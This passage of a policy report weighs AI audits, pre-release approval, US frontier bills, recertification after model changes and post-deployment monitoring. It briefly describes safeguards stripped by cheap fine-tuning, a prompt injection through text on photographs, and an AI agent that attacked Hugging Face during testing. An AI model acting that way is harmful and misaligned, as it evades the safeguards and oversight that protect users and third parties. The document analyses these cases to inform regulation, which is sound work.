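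The alliance would prefer companies to carry out impact assessments, in which they identify and reduce the risks of their own systems. These are cheaper, and companies already use them for privacy. But the conflict of interest remains because companies are still assessing themselves, so impact assessments are a poor replacement for an audit, though a good first step before one.

Business groups also worry about trade secrets. An auditor that sees how a developer trains its models could leak the details or use them when working for a competitor. That risk is a reason to bind auditors to secrecy and limit what they publish, but not to withhold evidence from them. Anthropic's proposal is a sensible compromise. Evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models. They could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or size, but would otherwise be largely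 free to publish their views, including any concerns about the developer's conduct during the review.

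## Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for frontier models, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a company cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The developer carries the burden of proof, so the model stays off the market while the evidence is inconclusive. After an audit, by contrast, the developer can usually still release the model, even if the auditor's report is highly critical.

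If the government can only stop a model that is already in use, the government has to justify stopping it. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". People could keep using a system until the department had grounds for an order.

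The history of thalidomide shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, found the safety data too thin and kept asking for more. She could not have proved that the drug was dangerous, so the power to stop sales alone would not have kept it off the market. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, some of them because the company had already given the drug to doctors as an experimental treatment.

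### How approval would work for a frontier model

Before a drug company tests a new drug in people, it submits laboratory and animal results to the FDA. It may begin trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. The trials usually have three phases, which start with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good enough, the FDA approves the drug for stated uses. The agency can later require further studies or withdraw its approval.

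In aviation, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply to a new design. The manufacturer then shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design complies. The FAA certifies the design, and each aircraft also needs its own certificate before it can fly. If a danger appears later, the agency can order airlines to repair or ground the aircraft.

*Certified Safe* proposes two similar gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. With some details filled in, the approval of a new model might run as follows:

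1. The developer tells the regulator how much computing power it will use, what abilities it expects the model to have and how it will protect the model from theft. Training is unlawful until the regulator agrees.
2. During training, the developer tests unfinished versions and reports any dangerous ability it did not expect.
3. The developer and the regulator test the finished model, both with and without its safeguards.
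4. The regulator refuses approval, grants it, or grants it with conditions. It might, for example, let the developer offer the model only through its own servers.
5. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports incidents. The regulator can tighten the conditions or withdraw approval.

At the first gate, the regulator can object before the developer has spent a billion dollars on training, when a refusal is easier to make and to accept. Because the model does not exist yet, the regulator cannot test it and has to rely on the developer's plans and on experience with earlier, smaller models. These models serve roughly the same purpose as animal tests do for drugs.

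### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects because it knows what the drug is for. Severe nausea may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, and the same model might help one person with homework and another with a cyberattack. A drug's intended use does not strictly limit how it is used either, because American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, but the patient still needs a prescription.

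AI models also have no real equivalent of a clinical trial. Researchers can randomly give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, and compare how well each group plans a difficult but harmless laboratory task. This experiment is useful, but it measures how much the model helps a typical volunteer. Unlike patients taking a medicine, some users may spend weeks looking for ways to make a model dangerous, so the regulator also needs to know what one skilled attacker among millions of users could do with it.

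Aviation has detailed design rules, but nobody can yet write comparable ones for neural networks. An airliner's wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect it to meet in service, and the FAA can check this because engineers understand why wings break.

Unlike a medicine that nobody has taken, a model can also cause harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a rule on release would not have covered. A September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), therefore calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. But internal use has no obvious starting date. Researchers run unfinished models every day, and requiring a regulator to approve each run would halt the work. A workable rule would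 need a clearer trigger, such as the first time a developer gives the model access to the internet or lets it write code for its successor.

### The American options in December 2026

Congress has many proposals but has not passed an approval law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but only one would require permission for every advanced model before release. The table compares them with the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June.

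| Scheme | Before release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer may give the government early access | The government |
| FRONTIER Act | No approval needed, but the government can block a dangerous model | Private assessors (IVOs) |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required | IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet government standards, and the government can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |

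The FRONTIER Act relies on emergency orders. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If there was no time for a full investigation, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

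These limits protect developers from a careless or hostile official, but they also make the power hard to use against serious dangers that are not imminent. Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a weapon, but nobody has tried to use it that way. The Secretary would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was "present or impending". Under an approval law, the same test results would be enough to refuse release. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues report that it still contains no binding federal safety standards.

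Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the closest of the three to the FDA's system, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. But it would leave the testing to private assessors, so its value would depend heavily on how independent they were.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would address the danger inside the laboratory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would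 be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress. The exception is emergency orders, which the Commerce Secretary could issue almost immediately.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes beyond approval. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. An approval law lets any developer that meets the standard proceed, whereas a permit under a ban is an exception to the prohibition. Stanciuc (2026) reported that month in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable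 for a vote on the Act.

The leading developers also want rules, though not necessarily approval before release. Dario Amodei has proposed regulating frontier AI like aviation, where the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft is safe. A draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress is much more cautious. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. This is not in itself a call for approval, because standards can exist without a regulator having to agree to a release.

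### What the administration requires now

No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access when planning a release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the accompanying classified tests. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as creating compulsory licensing.

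In practice, the government has had more control than this suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists the events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

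The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered or who could read it. In practice, the developer of a very capable model is under pressure to show it to the government early and to wait if officials ask, but cannot look up the standard the model has to meet.

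Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September. They have since promised to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls, as Stan reports, but they have not promised to seek approval for each release.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, since any company that saw what happened to Anthropic has good reason to ask first. But the arrangement lacks much of what makes approval useful, including a published standard, a requirement that every developer apply, and a formal decision that a developer can challenge. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make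 its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

### The argument for approval

The case for approval rests on the premise that some of the harm a model can do is irreversible. How much of it is irreversible depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do in June. If people can download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, no authority can recall every copy. Withdrawal also cannot undo help that the model has already given to someone making a weapon. The premise is therefore strong for downloadable models and for models with very dangerous abilities, but weak for something like the insurer's claims software,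 because the insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, with interest.

Requiring approval before release also assumes that tests can reveal the danger in time, which they sometimes do. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos had formidable hacking abilities, about two months before the government restricted it. But approval requires the developer to demonstrate safety, and a clean test result cannot rule out a dangerous ability. No useful model will pass if the regulator insists on proof that it is harmless. The regulator could instead approve every model in which testers have found nothing wrong, but that would in effect move the burden of proof back to the testers.

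According to *Certified Safe*, the main difficulties of approval include specifying when a model is ready for deployment and running reliable experiments on it. The best approach is probably for the regulator to list the abilities that worry it most, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. For each one, the developer would submit a safety case arguing either that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards are sufficient. This would not prove the model safe in general, but it would set a standard that the developer could meet.

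The argument also assumes that the government can judge the results. The FDA can assess drugs it could not have invented, and the government likewise need not be able to build a frontier model. But the FDA's reviewers see the data from each trial and can compare a new drug with thousands of earlier applications. An AI regulator would begin with only a few dozen models and would compete with the developers for staff. The NSA has long experience of cyberattacks, so the government can probably judge a model's hacking ability better than it can judge whether the model would deceive its developer. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to clearance in 12 days, but the tests are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review was thorough.

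The premises therefore support approval before release only for the fairly small class of models that might have specific, very dangerous abilities for which good tests exist.

### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects established companies. A $20 million review is 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion development budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. Drug regulation partly supports this worry, since small firms discover many new medicines but often sell them to large companies that can afford the final trials. The usual response is to exempt small developers. *Certified Safe* would cover only the largest projects, and the July FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

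An exemption addresses the objection about cost fairly well, although it may miss a cheap model with dangerous abilities. It helps less with delay. A new company with a model good enough to compete with the market leader's might wait six months for approval while the leader keeps selling a model that the regulator has already approved. Fixed deadlines would help, and so would a rule that the leader's next model must wait just as long.

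Delay also costs the public. The invented model discussed earlier brings $20 billion of benefits a year and might cause an accident costing $100 billion. A 30-day review would postpone about $1.6 billion of benefits. If people lose those benefits for good and the review prevents 70 per cent of such accidents, its expected savings exceed the lost benefits only if the chance of an accident is above about 2.3 per cent. For a six-month review, the chance must be more than 14 per cent.

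Drug regulation suggests that requiring approval before release can delay useful products. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries. Deaths among patients waiting for a drug are much less visible than deaths caused by a bad one, so a regulator that fears criticism will tend to be too slow.

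Supporters of approval can reply that a review need not add much delay if it begins while the developer is still finishing the product. They can also argue that the calculation treats a catastrophe as only a large financial loss. Anyone who gives extra weight to irreversible disasters should accept a review at a lower probability of catastrophe. Both replies are reasonable, but they favour a short review of a few models over a long review of many.

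Political misuse is a more serious objection because the current system already allows it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics. The think tank presents these cases as hypothetical, but it cites the administration's long dispute with Anthropic as a reason to take them seriously.

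Its remedy is to give the president only a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a veto by Congress. This would deal with open refusals better than with silence, because a hostile official could leave an application unanswered and a court would have no decision to review. The law could treat silence as approval after a fixed period, but American drug law once did this, with discouraging results. Before 1962 a new drug could go on sale after a set period, initially 60 days, unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market only by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. It would be safer to let the developer ask a court to order a decision by a certain date, without letting the model go on sale in the meantime.

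Approval before release can also miss harms that depend on the finished product and how people use it. A model may pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still refuse valid insurance claims once an insurer builds software on it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes the related criticism that the bill would give the government a great deal of information about developers but let it act only on large events. Three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident need not involve any harm, but an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophe, and financial damage counts only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it. If a model cost a million people $2,000 each in separate frauds, the damage would total $2 billion without meeting that threshold.

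Supporters can fairly answer that no single policy has to cover every harm, and that courts and consumer law can deal with frauds and refused claims. But a regulator that can only approve or ban a model has no good response to a moderate problem. It would do better if it could also set conditions, such as limits on who may use the model or which tools the model may control, and tighten them as evidence accumulated.

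## When a system changes after it was certified

Developers rarely leave a certified AI system unchanged for long. Suppose an assessor certifies version 3.2 of the insurer's claims software in January. By December, the developer has retrained it on newer claims, rewritten its instructions, replaced its language model and connected it to the insurer's payment system. The insurer has also started using it for flood damage. Any of these changes could affect how the software treats customers, and the assessor examined none of them.

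Any change to software is easy to detect, because a computer can calculate a digital fingerprint that changes if even one character does. But if every change ended the certificate, correcting a spelling mistake would end it too.

### Which changes matter

A better test is whether the evidence behind the certificate still holds. The safety case described earlier rests on two figures, the number of wrong refusals the software makes and the number of those that employees miss. Retraining the software could make the first figure wrong. A new screen that shows employees the software's recommendation before the photographs could make the second wrong, even though the model is unchanged. Correcting a spelling mistake would affect neither figure.

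Engineers can often apply this test to ordinary software by tracing which parts a change affects, but they cannot do this reliably for a neural network. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat. After any change to a model's weights, it is therefore safest to treat earlier tests of its behaviour as out of date until somebody repeats them, although a proof that separate code enforces a payment ceiling would still hold.

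Some cases remain difficult:

- **A safety patch.** Fraudsters discover that the software obeys instructions written on a photograph. The developer makes it ignore all text in pictures, but it then also ignores the date stamps that show when the damage happened, and refuses more valid claims.
- **A new tool for an agent.** The developer lets the software transfer money. Its error rate stays the same, but an error that used to produce a bad recommendation now produces a bad payment.
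- **Fine-tuning by a customer.** The insurer trains the software further on its own past decisions, which were unusually harsh. The developer may never find out.
- **An unchanged model in a changed world.** The hailstorm in the earlier example is a case of this.

The last case can also arise when another AI system changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the risk system improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work less well, even though nobody has altered it, because the scores it receives now differ from those in its original tests.

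### The legal tests

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

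CERRE, a think tank, applies this definition to the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it has done so if it just retrains the tool on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on such cases.

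A provider that describes many possible changes in its original assessment will need fewer new assessments later. This gives providers a reason to describe those changes broadly, and the provider of a CV tool also has the opportunity, because it carries out the assessment itself.

General-purpose models have no conformity assessment to repeat, but the European Commission still had to decide when a modified model becomes a new one with a new provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of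 10²³ for others. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under this guidance, the original provider's own changes never create a new model. The provider still has duties throughout the model's life. But computing power is a poor measure of danger when other people make the changes. The ten examples that removed the OpenAI model's safeguards required a minute fraction of the computing power used to train it.

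The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the US House of Representatives in July defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. Unlike the EU's computing threshold, this definition covers the release of weights without further training. But it is rather circular, because a developer must already know whether a change calls for an assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

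Such a modification would not require a new certificate. The developer would publish a report, by the day it deployed the modified model, with the results of any risk assessments it had carried out. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment by an IVO, a licensed private assessor.

| Case | EU AI Act, high-risk system | EU guidance, general-purpose model | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
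| Safety patch | New assessment only if the patch was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same model if the original provider makes the patch | New report only if deployment changes significantly |
| New tool for an agent | Probably a new assessment, unless planned | Same model, since the tool is part of the system | Probably a new report |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | New assessment if the change is substantial, and the customer becomes the provider | New model only above the computing threshold | New report when the developer first allows fine-tuning |
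| Unchanged model, changed world | No modification | No modification | No modification, but an IVO must report if its earlier finding no longer holds |

If new information or newly discovered capabilities invalidate an IVO's finding that a developer's safeguards are adequate, the IVO has seven days to report this. Under the EU's rules, the provider has to find the problem by monitoring the system in use, so the IVO's duty is a useful addition.

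### Approving changes in advance

The FDA allows medical device manufacturers to get future changes approved along with the original product by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that FDA guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

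A plan has three parts, which *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* describes as a list of modifications, a protocol with criteria for accepting them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Fibresolve shows how this works in practice. The program analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, some of whom work for its maker, report how the maker updated it under a plan:

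1. **The modification.** Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.
2. **The protocol.** The maker had to keep training patients separate from test patients. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1 for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). The maker also had to show that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points.
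3. **The risks.** Some patients have no measurement of lung capacity, and version 2 could not assess them properly. The maker kept version 1 for these patients, who made up 29 of the 300 in the test.

In the test, version 1 detected 34 of the 83 patients with the disease and version 2 detected 37. Specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. The change in sensitivity was plausibly between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 9.1 points. Version 2 therefore easily met the requirement, but the test did not establish that it was better.

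The test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. Comparing two versions of a program on old records can show that an update has not made it much worse, but not that either version works well on today's patients and scanners. Also, if a developer tests many updates on the same records, one update will eventually score well by luck.

It also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. If each update only has to be within 10 points of the sensitivity of the one before, five updates that each lose 4 points could pass and leave the device 20 points worse. Comparing every update with the original prevents this. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews updates this way and tests it on a program that predicts sepsis. When the researchers deliberately contaminated the training data, sensitivity fell to 70.2 per cent. This was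 above the minimum of 66 per cent but 2.1 points below the original, so the system referred the update to clinicians. The previous version had reached 80.9 per cent, though with more false alarms, so updates are worth comparing with their predecessors as well.

Most manufacturers have not used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. A plan helps only developers that can predict what they will want to change.

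The EU has no equivalent procedure, according to Afdideh and colleagues, although the AI Act exempts changes that a provider has specified in advance for a system that keeps learning. The American method would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Fibresolve answers one question about one disease, so its maker can repeat the same test after each update, but no single test covers everything a chatbot does.

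### When to certify again

The strictest policy is to recertify a system after every change. The main argument for it is that developers may misjudge which changes matter. In 2019 the Seattle Times reported that Boeing's original safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed the flight-control program could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA engineers learned of the change only after the first crash. If the change had required a new review, they would have seen the larger figure.

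But strict recertification can delay safety fixes. Suppose a fault in the claims software causes 20 wrong refusals a day, and the developer has a fix ready. If reassessment takes 60 days, the fault will cause another 1,200 wrong refusals in the meantime. Suppose also that releasing the fix immediately has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a fault that causes 100 wrong refusals a day for the five days until monitoring catches it. The expected number of wrong refusals from releasing early is then 25. Waiting makes sense mainly when a bad fix could do irreversible harm.

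The rule also gives developers bad incentives. A developer that pays for each assessment will save up its fixes for one large release, and may not look very hard for faults that would force it to pay for another assessment. American government agencies have long had a similar problem with encryption software, because a certificate under the federal FIPS 140 standard covers a specific version. When a developer repairs a security hole, the agency may have to choose between a certified version with the hole and a repaired version that is not yet certified.

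The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, deals with patches more sensibly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under Commission guidance, a security update usually does not count as a substantial modification, but can if it introduces new risks or changes the product's purpose. The Act's recitals also make clear that combining a new feature with a security fix does not exempt the feature (European Union, 2024). Otherwise developers could avoid review by attaching a small fix to every new feature.

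Recertifying on a schedule costs less, is more predictable and catches small changes that add up. If the claims software starts with 3 per cent wrong refusals and each monthly update adds 0.2 points, it passes the 4 per cent limit with the sixth update and reaches 5.4 per cent after a year, though no single update looks alarming. An annual assessment would detect this, but the certificate would have been wrong for about half the year. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns against rules so broad that they discourage improvements. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to its project, but the warning is reasonable, as the example of the delayed fix shows.

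A third policy is to certify the developer's process, on the theory that a careful developer will handle its own updates well. The FDA tried this in a pilot that began in 2017. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* describes the pilot as offering faster reviews to developers that demonstrated organisational excellence. Nine companies took part. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a scheme. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would also mostly assess a developer's process.

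Certifying the process is the only one of these policies that can keep up with daily updates. However, a developer with an orderly process can still release an unsafe product, as the discussion of management certificates showed. For a system with a narrow task, a change control plan is probably the best compromise, because the developer tests every version against criteria set in advance. The developer still runs those tests, so an outside assessor should repeat a random sample of them. Developers could release urgent fixes at once and have them reviewed within a few weeks, but a new purpose or a powerful new tool should require a fresh assessment before release.

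### Models that other people have altered

All these policies assume that somebody controls the changes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune the model, merge it with another or remove its safeguards, without telling the developer. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, for less than $200. Filters on the developer's servers offer no protection either, because a downloaded copy's inputs and outputs do not pass through them.

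A certificate for the original model is still useful to a buyer who wants that version. The assessor can publish the fingerprint of the certified file, and an insurer can check that its copy matches. But this doesn't protect people from somebody else's altered copy. If the certificate is supposed to protect them, the assessor also has to test what the model could be altered to do.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. This is much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, but it depends on the testers' skill and the methods they knew. Someone may find a better way to alter the model two years later, and nobody can recall the released copies.

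The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who had downloaded the weights before the order and altered them alone would probably be free to continue.

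## Continuous monitoring of systems in use

Nobody can foresee every change to an AI system or to the world around it, so someone has to monitor its performance after release. Monitoring can also reveal faults that were there from the start. If the insurer's claims software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a test on 3,000 old claims has only a 26 per cent chance of revealing it.

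### Who watches, and what they can see

The word "monitoring" covers four activities. A deployer can watch its own system, a developer can collect data from all its customers, companies can report incidents to an authority, and the authority can observe a system directly. For the claims software, they might look like this:

| Activity | What it records | Who sees the records | What triggers action |
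|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer watches its own system | Every claim, decision and appeal | The insurer's staff | Staff reverse more than 5 per cent of refusals |
| The developer collects data across customers | Error counts and sample cases from every insurer | The developer | One version, or one type of roof, has unusually many errors |
| Companies report incidents | A description of each harmful event | The authority, and sometimes the public | An event meets a legal definition |
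| The authority observes directly | Its own test results, and any logs it inspects | The authority | A bad result, a complaint or a suspicion |

The insurer has the most detailed records, but only of its own customers. If the software misjudges a rare kind of tile, ten insurers may each see one odd refusal and dismiss it. The developer would see all ten if the insurers agreed to report them, but it learns nothing from people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

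An authority that relies on reports learns only about events that a company noticed, recognised as reportable and disclosed. Direct observation avoids this problem but requires many skilled staff. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to require corrective measures, ask a provider to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California's ASSURE Act proposes stationing evaluators inside developers, where they would see even more. Some researchers also propose that governments track computing power.

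### How many decisions it takes to notice a change

Suppose the claims software reports a dangerously damaged roof as safe to live under for 1 customer in 10,000, and an update doubles that rate. The insurer wants to know how many decisions it must monitor before it can expect to notice the increase.

If the errors are rare and independent, the number in a batch of decisions follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. In 100,000 decisions, the insurer would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. Suppose it investigates whenever it counts 16 or more. At the old rate, chance alone produces a count that high 4.9 per cent of the time. At the new rate, the count reaches 16 about 84 per cent of the time. So 100,000 decisions are roughly enough to detect the doubling. With only 20,000, a threshold with a similar false-alarm rate would detect it 37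 per cent of the time.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. If the error rate rose tenfold, the insurer could watch 5,000 decisions, investigate after three errors, and have an 88 per cent chance of noticing.

These figures assume that the insurer knows the old rate exactly and recognises every dangerous error, which in practice means sending somebody to look at the roofs. They also assume that it checks only once. If it tested a fresh batch of 100,000 decisions every month, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for 19 errors before investigating would cut the chance of a false alarm to less than 1 per cent per batch, but the insurer would miss the doubling 38 per cent of the time.

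An authority that relies on reports needs far more decisions to detect the faulty update. If only one error in twenty leads to a report, it takes 2 million decisions to produce the same 10 or 20 reports. By then the update will have caused about 400 dangerous errors instead of 200. One in twenty is close to the reporting rate for drug side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

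The calculation also requires the share of problems that customers report to stay the same. If a newspaper writes about the software and customers become twice as likely to report a problem, the number of reports doubles even though the software has not changed.

An insurer that makes 500 decisions a day needs 200 days to reach 100,000, while a developer that collects full data from 20 such insurers needs ten days. This is a good argument for making developers pool data. It also suggests that authorities are unlikely to detect small changes from incident reports. Reports are better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, because a single clear case may be enough.

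### Legal duties and deadlines

The EU AI Act requires both providers and users of high-risk AI systems to monitor them. The provider of a CV-ranking tool, for example, must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Employers using the tool must monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties take effect for such tools in December 2027.

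The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers any malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A CV tool that unlawfully marks down women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. Freshfields explains that if an employer discovers the problem and the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer must report it itself. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

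American laws focus on frontier models. The table lists the main deadlines, including those in a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 if somebody may have died, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
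| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days |

The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* covers the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The trade publication The Paypers covered New York's reporting rules in November. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the worst incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

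The length of a reporting deadline matters less than the event that starts it. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's from the day the provider becomes aware of it. A developer that never reads its logs can therefore fail to notice an incident, in which case neither deadline starts.

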